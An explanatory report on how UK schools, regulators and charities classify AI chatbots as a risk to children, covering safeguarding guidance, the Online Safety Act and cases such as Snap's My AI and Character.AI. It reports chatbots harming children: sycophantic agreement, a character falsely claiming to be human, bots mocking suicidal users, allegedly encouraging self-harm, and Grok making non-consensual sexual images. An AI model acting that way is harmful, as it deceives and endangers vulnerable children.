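# How child safeguarding institutions classify AI chatbots as a risk

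## Safeguarding, online risk and chatbots in outline

Safeguarding is the UK term for protecting children from abuse, neglect and other harm, and for the duties of institutions to do so. It covers everyone under 18, and harm online as well as at home, at school or on the street. Since 2023, institutions with these duties have had to decide what kind of danger an AI chatbot is. A chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language. The best known is ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. Schools, regulators, government departments and charities have variously treated chatbots as online services, sources of harmful content, contacts, products and companions.

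The label affects how people respond to a chatbot. School staff who see it as a source of bad material will try to block that material, while a regulator who sees it as a product will ask what the manufacturer tested before releasing it.

### Who protects children in the UK

Safeguarding is wider than child protection, which deals with children who are suffering, or are likely to suffer, significant harm. It also includes noticing that a child is struggling and finding help before the problem gets worse. The Department for Education (DfE), which runs schools policy in England, called protection from abuse and neglect "a fundamental right for all children" in its *Keeping children safe in education 2026 government consultation* (2026).

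Schools do much of this work because their staff see children nearly every day. In England they follow the Department for Education's *Keeping children safe in education* (2015), or KCSIE, which the department has revised almost every year since. The current edition took effect on 1 September 2026. KCSIE is statutory guidance, which ranks below an Act of Parliament. Bridget Phillipson, the Education Secretary, told Parliament in February 2026 that all schools and colleges "must have regard to" it (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Mowbray Education's *Safeguarding Children Safe in Education September 2026* (2026) explains that "must" marks a legal duty, while "should" marks advice that a school follows unless it has a good reason not to. All staff have to read the first part of KCSIE in full, including those who do not work directly with children.

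Each school has a designated safeguarding lead (DSL), a senior member of staff who receives concerns about children and decides how to respond. If a teaching assistant overhears a pupil say that she has stopped eating, the assistant tells the DSL, who considers the remark alongside whatever else the school knows about her. The DSL may then arrange support inside the school, bring in other agencies or refer the girl to the local authority. Because concerns can arise when the DSL is not at work, the DfE now expects schools to have robust cover, such as a confidential shared mailbox. According to SWGfL's *Keeping Children Safe in Education 2026* (2026), the DSL must also understand filtering and monitoring, the school systems that block harmful material and alert staff to worrying use.

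The school is part of a larger system that also includes children's social care, the police and health services, according to the draft staff summary of the Department for Education's *Keeping children safe in education* (2026). Local authorities run children's social care and, with their partners, offer help in tiers. Early help starts as soon as a concern appears, and the school or a health service often leads it. Family Help is a newer service that combines targeted early help, which needs the family's consent, with support for a "child in need" under section 17 of the Children Act 1989. If social workers have reason to suspect significant harm, section 47 of the Act requires the local authority to make enquiries.

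KCSIE applies only to England, and the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland issue their own guidance. Ofcom covers the whole UK. It regulates broadcasting, telecoms and post, and under the Online Safety Act 2023 it makes certain online services assess and reduce risks to their users. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* explains that some chatbots fall outside the Act. Ofcom deals with companies and their systems and does not take on individual children's cases. In the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, told MPs that online safety had added 450 people to the organisation, and that they had spent a year and a half writing codes. He explained that enforcement has to come after the codes, because without them Ofcom has nothing to measure a company's response against.

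Charities and paid advisers work between these authorities and the adults who look after children. The NSPCC, a children's charity, runs the Childline helpline and briefs schools on each new edition of KCSIE. Internet Matters, a non-profit that advises families, warned in its *Me Myself AI Report* (2025) that children may come across inaccurate information or inappropriate content in chatbots, and that more human-like chatbots could make real and artificial relationships harder to tell apart. SWGfL, an online-safety charity, explains KCSIE to schools and advertises a discount on its reporting and safeguarding tools on the same page. Only members can read the summary in The Key's *Keeping Children Safe in Education (KCSIE)*. A busy DSL may therefore learn of a new rule from an organisation that is also selling something, though this doesn't make the advice wrong.

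One of these advisers, Our Safer Schools, says that "a child disclosing distress to a chatbot is not being safeguarded." Safeguarding depends on a concern reaching an adult who has a duty to act on it. If a pupil tells a chatbot instead of a teacher that she has stopped eating, an adult with that duty may never find out.

### The four Cs of online risk

KCSIE sorts online risks into four categories, known as the four Cs. The examples for content, conduct and commerce come from an account of the 2026 draft in Tes, an education magazine.

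- **Content:** the child comes across harmful material, such as racist posts.
- **Contact:** the child is on the receiving end of a harmful interaction, such as messages from an adult who poses as a teenager.
- **Conduct:** the child's own behaviour online causes harm or makes it more likely, as when a pupil sends an explicit image.
- **Commerce:** the child faces a financial or commercial risk, such as online gambling.

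The scheme comes from academic research. In the late 2000s EU Kids Online, a European research network led by Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics, sorted online risks into three Cs according to the child's role: recipient of content, participant in contact, or actor in conduct. Tanya Byron's 2008 review of children and new technology for the UK government used the same three headings. In 2021 Livingstone and Mariya Stoilova's *The 4Cs: Classifying Online Risk to Children* added a fourth, "contract", for arrangements, usually commercial, that bind or exploit the child. Examples included scams, gambling and "dark patterns", which are designs that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make. Livingstone and Stoilova linked contact risks to adults and conduct risks to other children. They listed separately some risks that cut across all four headings, including threats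 to privacy and mental health.

The DfE adopted a fourth C in the 2021 edition of KCSIE but called it commerce, and gave gambling, inappropriate advertising, phishing and financial scams as examples. It left out persuasive design and the cross-cutting risks, which also appear in the typology of the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, points out that KCSIE uses four of the five categories in that typology. These omissions matter for chatbots because the main risks of a product that keeps a lonely child talking for hours are persuasive design and harm to mental health, rather than gambling or phishing.

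Since 2021 the DfE has kept the four headings and lengthened the lists beneath them. The 2025 edition added misinformation and disinformation to the content list, according to Safeguarding Network's *KCSiE 2025 Summary of Changes* (2025). The 2026 edition added extreme sexual or physical violence to the content list and AI applications that simulate human interaction to the contact list.

### How many children use chatbots

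On 24 November 2026 Ofcom published research under the headline *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots*. The main figures appear in Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK*: 81% of 11- to 17-year-olds had used a chatbot in the previous six months, compared with 64% of adults. Of the children who used chatbots, 35% did so daily. Among users aged 8 to 17, 9% had turned to a chatbot for company or someone to talk to.

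*When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026), from the Irish online-safety group Children of the Digital Age, adds that Ofcom surveyed 2,004 children aged 8 to 17, and their parents, in August and September 2026, and that 53% of child users had used a chatbot for schoolwork or homework. It gives the 81% figure for chatbot use as covering internet users aged 8 to 17, not 11 to 17, so the age range should be treated with some care. A secondary school of 1,000 pupils that matched the survey would have about 810 chatbot users, of whom around 280 would use one every day and around 70 would have used one for company.

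The companionship figure depends heavily on the wording of the question. In research from earlier in the year, Ofcom (2026) found that 56% of 8 to 17-year-olds used AI and that 11% had used it as someone to talk to or "as a friend". A separate poll for the phone company Vodafone, reported in The Independent's *Third of children who use AI chatbots*, asked users whether they would describe the technology as like a friend, and 31% agreed. A child can agree with that description without ever having used a chatbot for company. According to Children of the Digital Age, a child who asks a chatbot for advice about a quarrel may also not think of the exchange as companionship. The 9% is therefore a poor guide to how many children have personal conversations with chatbots, and no figure in the survey measures harm.

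Adults also cannot tell much from the type of chatbot, because a child can start using one for homework and confide in it the same evening. In *Talking to machines*, Australia's online-safety regulator, eSafety, distinguishes AI assistants, which companies present as tools for tasks and learning, from AI companions, which they present as sources of friendship and emotional support. It adds that the boundary is blurring, since both now offer memory, personalisation and human-like conversation.

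### How a chatbot learns to behave

Each chatbot runs on a large language model, a mathematical system with billions of adjustable numbers. Its developer first trains it on a vast body of text. The model predicts the next word, and the training program compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the numbers slightly to make a better prediction more likely. After an enormous number of these steps, the model can continue almost any piece of writing. The developer then trains it on examples of good conversations and makes the kinds of reply that human raters or other models score highly more likely. When a child types a message, the model calculates which words are likely to come next given the conversation so far, selects one, and repeats the calculation. It can reproduce some passages from its training text, but most replies are new, and the same question may get a different answer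 each time.

Training therefore gives a model a set of tendencies. If raters prefer replies that agree with them, training makes agreement more likely, and the result is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. A website moderator can delete an offensive post, but a developer who finds a bad tendency has to retrain the model, change its instructions or add a filter, and then run experiments to learn whether the tendency has weakened.

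### Content harm and behavioural failure

Content harm is harm from a particular piece of material, which an adult can judge on its own. UK regulation lists such material in detail. In Lazarus's (2026) conference slides, the top tier, "primary priority content", covers pornography and material on suicide, self-harm and eating disorders, and the next tier covers violent, hateful and bullying material. A behavioural failure is a tendency of the model to act against the user's interests or its developer's intentions, and it is often visible only across a whole conversation or many users.

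If a fourteen-year-old girl asks a chatbot how to hide an eating disorder from her parents and it lists several methods, anyone who read the reply would see the problem. Harm is harder to spot when each message looks kind on its own. For example, another girl of the same age might describe a quarrel with her friends every night for a month, with the chatbot taking her side each time, and by the end of the month she has stopped speaking to them.

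Ofcom has begun to write about the second sort of case. According to Children of the Digital Age, its discussion paper on AI companions, *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), deals with risks that go beyond individual harmful messages. Children of the Digital Age adds that researchers have yet to establish how often these problems occur or what their consequences are. The World Economic Forum's *How to design safer digital systems for children* (2026) similarly distinguishes existing harms that AI accelerates from risks in the systems' design. One of its examples is that children disclose sensitive details more readily when an exchange feels conversational and free of judgement.

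The two kinds of harm can overlap. The reply about hiding an eating disorder is harmful content and also evidence that the model's safeguards failed. A behavioural failure can also consist of a single sentence. Phillips reports in *The Ticker Tape* that when a user asked a chatbot on the companion service Character.ai in November 2026 whether it was human, the answer began "Yes, I am". No list of harmful content includes that sentence. Whether it counts as a failure is arguable, since the chatbot was playing a character and may have done what its designers wanted, but a child who believed the answer would still be misled.

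### The four parts of a threat model

A threat model describes who or what causes a harm, by what route, to whom, and who is expected to stop it. The term comes from computer security, where engineers use threat models to decide which attacks to defend against. Every classification of chatbots contains a threat model, even if nobody has written it down. The table compares a familiar online danger, an adult grooming a child through a game, with a harmful chatbot conversation.

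| Part | Grooming through a game | A harmful chatbot conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what causes the harm | An adult who intends to abuse a child | Disputed: the model, its developer, or the person who designed the character |
| By what route | Private messages | A single reply, or many replies that add up |
| To whom | The children whom this adult can reach | Any child who uses the model, and some far more than others |
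| Who is expected to stop it | The game company, the school and the police | Depends on how an institution classifies the chatbot |

In the grooming case the four answers support one another. There is a culprit with an intention, so the company can ban the account, the police can make an arrest and the DSL can refer the child for help. With a chatbot the first answer is uncertain, which makes the others uncertain too. The same model may be talking to millions of children at once, with no intention that a court would recognise. The power to act is also divided. A DSL can help the girl who has stopped speaking to her friends, but retraining the model is up to the developer, who will probably never hear of her.

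## How chatbots came to the notice of schools and regulators

Most UK institutions first dealt with chatbots because of a particular event, such as a new feature in a messaging app or a newspaper story. They applied their existing rules, so they looked for the kinds of harm those rules covered.

### The voice assistant's dare

In December 2021, nearly a year before ChatGPT's release, a ten-year-old girl asked Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, for a challenge. It suggested a dare with a coin and a live plug that could have given her a serious electric shock. Her mother, Kristin Livdahl, warned about it on Twitter, and the BBC and other outlets reported the story. Amazon then updated Alexa, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon releases update after Alexa issues dangerous ‘challenge’ to child* (2021).

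Alexa had taken the dare from an online article. The answer that Livdahl posted, which appears in Tom's Guide's *Alexa tells 10-year-old to touch penny to outlet*, begins "Here's something I found on the web" and names the site. SiliconANGLE adds that the article was a warning about such challenges, so a moderator who checked it would have found nothing to remove. The fault was in Alexa's software, which had picked out the description of the dare and left out the warning.

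Amazon treated the event as a bad answer that needed correcting. That works fairly well for a system that repeats text from the web, because the company can block a particular passage. A chatbot built on a language model could suggest a similar dare in new wording, so there would be no passage to block. Correcting an answer also does not address the trust that a child may place in a familiar device at home.

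### Homework, workload and the school filter

The Department for Education (DfE) set out its position on tools like ChatGPT in March 2023. The education press led its coverage with homework. Booth and Walker reported in *ChatGPT* that schools "may wish to review" their homework policies, and that exam boards had published guidance on AI and cheating the day before.

The Department for Education's statement *Generative artificial intelligence in education* (2023) covers cheating as one subject among several. The department gave schools four key messages. It said that public access to the technology brings opportunities and challenges, and that AI could reduce teachers' workload. It told schools to keep taking reasonable steps against malpractice, which includes pupils passing off a chatbot's work as their own. Finally, it asked them to protect their data, staff and pupils, listing harmful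 content last, after personal data and cyber security.

In the part of the statement headed "Minimising harm", the DfE followed the same order. It started with privacy, moved on to scam emails, and only near the end told schools to ensure that children were not "accessing or creating harmful or inappropriate content, including through generative AI". For details, it referred them to KCSIE and to its standard on filtering and monitoring. The DfE had recognised a safeguarding problem within four months of ChatGPT's release, but it treated the chatbot as one more source of bad material for the school's filter to catch. The DfE did not discuss pupils who talk to chatbots on their phones at home, where the school's filter does not protect them because it covers only the school's own IT system.

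While warning staff about scam emails, the DfE's statement noted that people "interact with generative AI differently" and that its output may seem "more authoritative and believable". This matters a good deal if a fourteen-year-old is asking a chatbot whether she needs to see a doctor, but the DfE used the point only to support its advice on cyber security.

That summer the Department for Education asked for evidence on how people were using generative AI in education. It wanted to hear from teachers and other practitioners, technology companies and AI experts, according to its *Generative AI call for evidence summary of responses*. Its first detailed demands about how a chatbot should behave towards pupils came later, in its product standards.

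### My AI and the Information Commissioner

Snapchat, a messaging app with many teenage users, released a chatbot called My AI to paying UK subscribers on 27 February 2023 and to all other UK users on 19 April. My AI ran on OpenAI's technology and kept short summaries of earlier conversations to refer back to. According to *Investigation into chatbot*, a blog post by the law firm Anthony Collins, it could also reply in a group chat as if it were another user. Before the general release, 13- to 17-year-olds made up about 35.5% of its average daily users.

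In this case the concern came from a regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in the UK. The ICO met Snap, the company behind Snapchat, on 20 April 2023, the day after the chatbot's general release. UK law requires a company to write a data protection impact assessment before it uses personal data in a way likely to create a high risk for people. The assessment must describe what the company will do with the data, what could go wrong and how the company will reduce the risks. When the ICO asked to see Snap's assessment, Snap replied that it was a "live document" and that it did not want to share it, so the ICO used its formal powers to obtain it.

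On 6 October 2023 the ICO issued a preliminary enforcement notice. If it had made the notice final, Snap might have had to withdraw My AI from UK users until it had assessed the risks properly, as the ICO's *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap* (2023) explained. The ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024) lists three risks that, in the Commissioner's provisional view, Snap had failed to assess:

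- advertising aimed at 13- to 17-year-olds;
- the large-scale use of sensitive data, such as information about ethnic origin or sexual orientation;
- the likelihood that users, and teenagers especially, would not understand what happened to their data.

The list does not include the risk that a teenager might come to depend on the chatbot, although a Snap document from April 2023 had described My AI as an "AI best friend". Snap raised that risk itself in November 2023, when it sent the ICO its fifth assessment. One of the seven risks it identified was that teenagers might share too much with My AI or rely on it excessively for emotional support, and become isolated or lonely. Boardman's *Snap My AI* separates the risks that the ICO highlighted from those that Snap added, and puts loneliness among Snap's additions.

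The ICO closed the case in May 2024 after the Commissioner decided that Snap's fifth assessment met the legal requirements. In *We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks* (2024), Stephen Almond, the ICO's director of regulatory risk, called the investigation "a warning shot for industry". The Commissioner did not decide whether My AI was safe for teenagers, or whether Snap was right to predict that users would be more cautious with a chatbot than with a search engine.

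The Commissioner also accepted Snap's explanation for a mistake in its first four assessments. They had recorded a "high" remaining risk to teenagers, which would have required the company to consult the ICO before the launch. Snap said that staff had meant to write "medium" and that nobody had noticed. The Commissioner remarked that such an important error had gone uncorrected four times.

The ICO began with advertising and sensitive data, the usual concerns of a data protection regulator, though the law could have taken it further. The Commissioner reads data protection law as protecting people's rights and freedoms in general, and in his guidance he tells companies to consider any harm their use of data may cause, which is broad enough to include loneliness.

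### Abuse images made with AI

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a non-profit that finds child sexual abuse images online and works to remove them. In 2023 it found that offenders were making such images with AI image generators, a different kind of generative AI from chatbots. The first examples its analysts saw that spring had obvious faults, such as backgrounds that did not line up. Six months later, IWF (2023) reported that even trained analysts had difficulty telling some AI-generated images from photographs.

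The IWF spent a month examining one dark web forum and found 20,254 AI-made images. Twelve analysts assessed the 11,108 that seemed most likely to be criminal, according to The Decoder's *Experts report alarming rise in AI-generated child pornography content*. *Global collaboration needed as thousands of AI-generated child sexual abuse images emerge* (Munoz Aroca, 2023) reports that 2,978 images broke UK law, and that 2,562 of those were realistic enough for the law to treat them as real. The IWF chose a forum where offenders gather, so these figures do not indicate how common such images were elsewhere.

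In this case an old category worked well. The analysts applied laws from 1978 and 2009 that were broad enough to cover images no camera had taken. The threat model was also familiar, in that an offender makes or shares the material, it harms a child, and authorities can remove it. The problem has since become more serious. The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) reports that the organisation assessed 8,029 AI-made images and videos as realistic abuse in 2025. But these laws depend on judging each image on its own, so they offer little help with behavioural failures by chatbots.

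### Character.AI in 2024

Character.AI is a service where users invent characters and share them. A user writes a character's name and description, and a language model writes what the character says. Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded the company.

British newspapers were warning about the service by January 2024. A Mail on Sunday reporter had posed as a child and told its chatbots of suicidal thoughts, and some had replied with mockery. SACPA, a safeguarding association, republished a Telegraph column on the findings, *Vicious AI chatbots reach a new, merciless low* (2024). The columnist compared the replies to cyberbullying and complained that Parliament had weakened the Online Safety Act's approach to material that is legal but harmful. Ian Russell, whose 14-year-old daughter Molly took her own life in 2017 after viewing suicide material online, instead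 criticised the company's conduct before release, as people usually do with an unsafe product. He said it had given young people the technology without "even basic steps being taken to identify and mitigate risks".

In October 2024 Megan Garcia, from Florida, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide earlier that year. He began using Character.AI in 2023 and became deeply attached to a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. Garcia alleged that the company failed to prevent a relationship that led him to withdraw from his family, and that the service did not respond adequately when he expressed thoughts of self-harm (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*).

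About a week later, The Telegraph found chatbots on Character.AI that imitated Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey, a 16-year-old murdered by two teenagers in 2023. The BBC's *'Sickening' Molly Russell chatbots found on Character.ai* reported that the Molly Rose Foundation, a charity set up in Molly's memory, called this an "utterly reprehensible failure of moderation". The NSPCC accused the company of putting growth and profit before safety (Carroll, 2024, *'A gut punch'*). Character.AI said that users had made the chatbots and that it had deleted them once it knew about them. Its terms already banned impersonation.

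Moderation is a term from social media, where users post material and the company takes some of it down. The term suited the imitation chatbots because the person who made each one had broken a rule and staff could delete its profile. It did not cover what the chatbots would have said to a child, because the model would have generated those words. Garcia's complaint was even harder to describe as a moderation problem, because her son's chatbot did not impersonate a real person and she objected to how the whole service had treated him over many conversations. Ofcom's *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (November 2024) cited both cases when it reminded companies which chatbots the Online Safety Act covers.

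### The lawsuit and its outcome

Garcia's lawyers argued that Character.AI was a defective product. The developers asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects free speech, covered the chatbots' output. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to continue. She was "not prepared" to treat the output as speech at that stage, according to a report published by Middle Tennessee State University, but she let the company rely on its users' right to receive that output. She dismissed the claim that the defendants had intentionally caused emotional distress, Futurism reported.

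The judge also limited the product argument. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes her ruling that the app was a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in it "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". A missing age check is clearly a matter of design, but a chatbot that tells a lonely teenager it loves him is harder to classify, because its designers' choices reach the user only as words.

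In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others from New York, Colorado and Texas, so no jury decided whether the app was defective or had contributed to her son's death. Two Texas families had alleged, among other things, that a chatbot encouraged one young person to harm himself and suggested that killing his parents could be a reasonable response to limits on his screen time, according to Fortune (2025). Fortune (2026) reported that the companies did not disclose the terms and that the court filings contained no admission of liability. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). By then OpenAI was facing similar lawsuits over ChatGPT.

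### Limits on under-18s, and bankruptcy

In autumn 2025 Character.AI said it would stop users under 18 from having back-and-forth conversations with any of its chatbots. Duffy reported that the company acknowledged questions about "how teens do, and should, interact with this new technology". A year earlier it had deleted the imitations and, in response to Garcia's lawsuit, promised stricter safety features for under-18s. The new limit works only if the company knows how old its users are. When the Telegraph's columnist signed up with an invented date of birth, before the limit was announced, the service asked for no further proof.

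Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character.AI and accused it of subjecting children to an "uncontrolled experiment", a charge that Phillips supports. On 12 October 2026 the company filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, a US procedure that lets a company keep operating under court supervision. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and said it would close the platform if no suitable buyer came forward.

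Character.AI attributed its bankruptcy to high costs as well as the lawsuits featured in the headline of CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), according to a court application quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). The application also describes Character.AI as an "entertainment platform", a label that makes it easier to excuse a character that claims to be human.

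The sale also revived the ICO's original question of what happens to children's data. Phillips warned that the company held a vast collection of sensitive conversations, some with very young users, and might sell them. In early December 2026 the company announced that a buyer had bid more than $32 million for the platform, subject to the court's approval, and that the transfer would exclude the accounts and data of under-18s.

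### Early warnings and limited powers

Institutions tended to use the nearest familiar label, but some people described the newer problem early on. Garcia's lawyers alleged that Google employees had done so in 2021, when the company decided not to launch an early version of the Character.AI model. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, recounts the allegation that the employees feared users might "ascribe too much meaning to the text", because people naturally assume that fluent language comes from someone who is accountable for it. This is weak evidence of what Google knew, since it is one side's allegation in a case that never reached trial, and the warning was about users in general rather than children. Snap's fifth assessment is stronger evidence because it named teenagers and loneliness, and a UK regulator had it eleven months before Garcia sued.

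The choice of label therefore depended at least as much on legal powers as on a failure to notice. The ICO enforces data protection law and has no general power to decide how much like a friend a chatbot should be. The DfE can tell schools in England what to do, but its guidance does not bind a company in California. Garcia had more freedom because a private claimant can choose the legal argument that best fits the complaint. Her case led a court to consider the design of the chatbot itself.

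## Chatbots as online services under the Online Safety Act

Ofcom's main power over chatbots comes from the Online Safety Act 2023, which Parliament designed around social media, search engines and pornography sites. The Act has no separate category for chatbots, so whether it covers one depends on what else the service lets people do. Two chatbots that give a child identical replies can therefore have different legal duties.

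### The three tests

In an open letter of November 2024, Ofcom explained how the Act's definitions apply to chatbots. A company can treat the definitions as three questions about its service, and the Act applies if the answer to any of them is yes.

A company runs a user-to-user service under the Act if its users can encounter what other users share or create, as they can on social media apps. Ofcom's examples include apps where people can share a chatbot's text, images or videos with other users, or where several people can talk to a chatbot in a group chat. This applies whether the chatbot is the app's main feature or a small part of it. Snapchat's My AI, which could reply in group chats, therefore counts as part of a user-to-user service, and so does a site where users build their own chatbots and publish them for others.

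Next, the company has to check whether its tool searches more than one website or database, which would make it a search service. Ofcom's example was a tool that answers a health question with live results from advice websites and patient forums.

A service that publishes pornographic images, video or audio must use "highly effective age assurance", which means reliable checks on whether a user is an adult. Ofcom's description of this rule does not mention text, so a chatbot that only writes sexual messages seems to fall outside it.

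In its December 2025 explainer, Ofcom said that the Act does not apply to a chatbot if all three of these conditions hold: people can interact only with the chatbot and not with other users, it does not search multiple websites or databases, and it cannot generate pornographic content. A company could therefore bring its chatbot under the Act by adding a share button, even if the chatbot's responses to children stayed the same.

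Even then, the Act may not cover everything the chatbot produces. In an update on 3 February 2026, Ofcom (2026) explained that the main safety duties, in Part 3 of the Act, apply only to material that users share with each other or that people encounter in or through search results. Part 3 does not cover a reply that the chatbot produces in a private conversation without searching the internet. If the reply is pornographic, the age-check rules in Part 5 may still apply.

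### Why a chatbot's words can be "user-generated"

Text written by a chatbot can count as user-generated content under the Online Safety Act, because the Act is concerned with how material reaches people. According to Ofcom, the term includes anything that a user generates, uploads or shares and that other users can encounter. If a boy asks a chatbot for a cruel poem about a classmate and posts it in a group, the Act treats the poem as if he had written it himself, whether he made it on the same platform or somewhere else.

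This rule closes an obvious loophole, since otherwise people could avoid the Act by having a chatbot write their abuse or fraud for them.

Ofcom's interpretation goes further for characters that users make. It counts any text, image or video that such a character produces as user-generated content, even if the user supplied only a name and a few lines of description and the model wrote the rest. This gives Ofcom some authority over conversations that only the child sees. A company would be most likely to challenge this part of the letter. It could argue that a character's private reply does not fit Ofcom's 2026 update, which described user-generated content as content "shared by users with each other".

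### What companies have to prevent

Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) describes two sets of duties for companies that run user-to-user services. The first set, in effect since March 2025, protects users of all ages from illegal content. A company must assess the risk that people will encounter such content, reduce that risk, and quickly take down the most serious kinds when it learns of them. The second set, in effect since July 2025, applies to services that children are likely to use and covers content that is harmful to children, even if it is legal for adults.

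Companies must use systems designed to prevent children of any age from encountering primary priority content, the top tier, which includes pornography and material on suicide and eating disorders. The second tier covers violent, hateful and bullying material, as well as encouragement to take harmful substances or attempt dangerous stunts, such as the dare that Alexa suggested in 2021. The Act's third tier covers any other kind of content that presents a material risk of significant harm to an appreciable number of children in the UK.

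The last tier lets the Act cover some new problems. A company might find, for example, that messages begging a child not to log off cause serious distress to many users. But the company would still have to identify a kind of content, and sycophancy is hard to define as one because agreeing with a child is usually harmless.

Parliament also required Ofcom to review, at least every three years, content that is harmful to children. Ofcom's *Report on content harmful to children* (2026), published on 22 October, is the first such review. The duty is to report on content, so it does not oblige Ofcom to examine how a chatbot behaves over weeks of conversation.

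Companies choose their safety measures based on the risks they identify, so much depends on their own risk assessments. Ofcom (2026) reviewed 104 assessments in 2025 and had serious concerns about those of 11 platforms. Ofcom found that Snapchat's assessment of illegal content did not reflect how likely such content was to appear on the app. A first revision did not satisfy the regulator, and Snapchat raised its risk ratings "across the board" only after Ofcom threatened formal action. The same company had sent the Information Commissioner five versions of an assessment for My AI. Both cases suggest that regulators have to read these assessments critically. Ofcom can demand an assessment only from a service that the Act covers.

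### Three chatbots and one question

Suppose a fourteen-year-old girl asks three chatbots how to hide an eating disorder from her parents, and all three give her the same list of methods.

The first chatbot plays a strict ballet teacher on a site where users publish their own characters, and another user wrote its description. Under Ofcom's interpretation, the chatbot's reply is user-generated content of a kind that companies must keep from children of all ages. The company should have assessed this risk before the girl signed up. It must also give her or her parents an easy way to report the reply, and Ofcom can take action if the company's systems are inadequate.

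The second is an assistant that can search the web. If it took the methods from a forum it had just searched, they are search content and the Act covers them. If the model produced them from its training, Part 3 does not apply, though the wording may be the same. An assistant can switch between the two within a conversation. The girl may not notice, and her parents would have trouble establishing afterwards whether the reply came from a search or from training.

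The third is a companion app whose characters all come from the company. Users cannot share anything, and the app neither searches the web nor produces pornography. The Online Safety Act places no duties on the company, so it does not have to assess the risk to children, check anyone's age or answer complaints. Other laws still apply, including data protection law, but Ofcom cannot use this Act to ask why the chatbot gave the girl that advice.

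| Service | Test it meets | Is the reply covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Library of user-made characters | User-to-user | Yes, on Ofcom's reading |
| Assistant that searches the web | Search | Only if it came from a search |
| Closed one-to-one companion | None | No |

These duties are not proportionate to the danger. The closed companion encourages the most personal conversations of the three but has the fewest duties. The distinction made sense when programs that talked to one person at a time were too limited to need many rules, unlike services that host strangers' posts.

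### The Novi investigation

On 15 January 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation into Novi Ltd, which runs an AI companion character service at joi.com. According to Ofcom, the service had nearly 6.5 million monthly users worldwide in late 2025 and between 100,000 and 300,000 in the UK.

Ofcom's *Investigation into Novi Ltd's compliance* (2026) raises concerns that the company may not have used highly effective age checks to keep children away from pornographic content, and may not have carried out and recorded an assessment of whether children were likely to use the service. The case was still open in June 2026, and Ofcom had not published a finding that Novi broke the law.

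Ofcom chose a question that the Act allows it to answer. If it finds against Novi, the likely remedy is a proper age check. This would keep children off the service or away from its adult features, so it could protect them from much more than pornography. But an age check would not affect how the companions treat users who pass it. The case also would not help with a companion that is never sexual but encourages a thirteen-year-old to rely on it.

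### X and Grok

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI. People can use it as a separate service or through an account on the social network X. In early January 2026 there were widespread reports that people were using the Grok account to make and share sexual images of real people, including children. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later.

Ofcom is investigating whether X assessed and reduced the risk of such images spreading on its network. In February, Ofcom said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service "because of the way the Act relates to chatbots". It was still considering whether xAI had broken the separate rules on age checks for pornography.

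If a man asks the Grok account on X for a sexual image of a colleague and the image appears on the network, X has duties to prevent and remove it because other users can encounter it, and Ofcom can enforce those duties. If he makes the same image in the standalone Grok service and keeps it on his phone, Ofcom has no equivalent power over the company whose model made it. The man may be committing a crime in either case, because since 6 February 2026 the law has prohibited creating such an image, or asking for one, without the person's consent.

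Ofcom considered more than X's account of its own systems. In February it announced a "behavioural audit" of X and of Grok on X, which its researchers would carry out that month and in March using accounts and devices managed by Ofcom, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. Such a test can show what a chatbot does when someone uses it, which a written risk assessment may not.

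By October Ofcom had identified a fault in X's child protections that, in certain circumstances, let users who had not proved they were adults open pornographic material. Ofcom noted that the fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok that had prompted the investigation. X changed its systems, and on 14 October Ofcom decided to focus on illegal content and set aside X's duties to protect children. It made no findings on those duties and may return to them.

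The case remains open. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reported that Ofcom had disclosed new restrictions on Grok. It also repeated a Reuters finding that Grok had still been producing sexualised images on request, even when users said that the people shown had not consented. If Ofcom decides that X broke the law, it can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

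### Two proposals in the House of Lords

By March 2026 the government had accepted that the Act had an "uneven application" to services like these. In *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*, Hanson and Levitt (2026) described the unregulated services as those that draw answers only from their own model and have no feature for sharing content. The closed companion in the example above is such a service.

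On 18 March the House of Lords debated two remedies, both proposed as amendments to the Crime and Policing Bill. The government wanted to let the Secretary of State extend the Online Safety Act by regulations, which ministers can make without a new bill. Baroness Kidron, an independent peer who campaigns for children's safety online, wanted new criminal offences for companies that supply dangerous chatbots.

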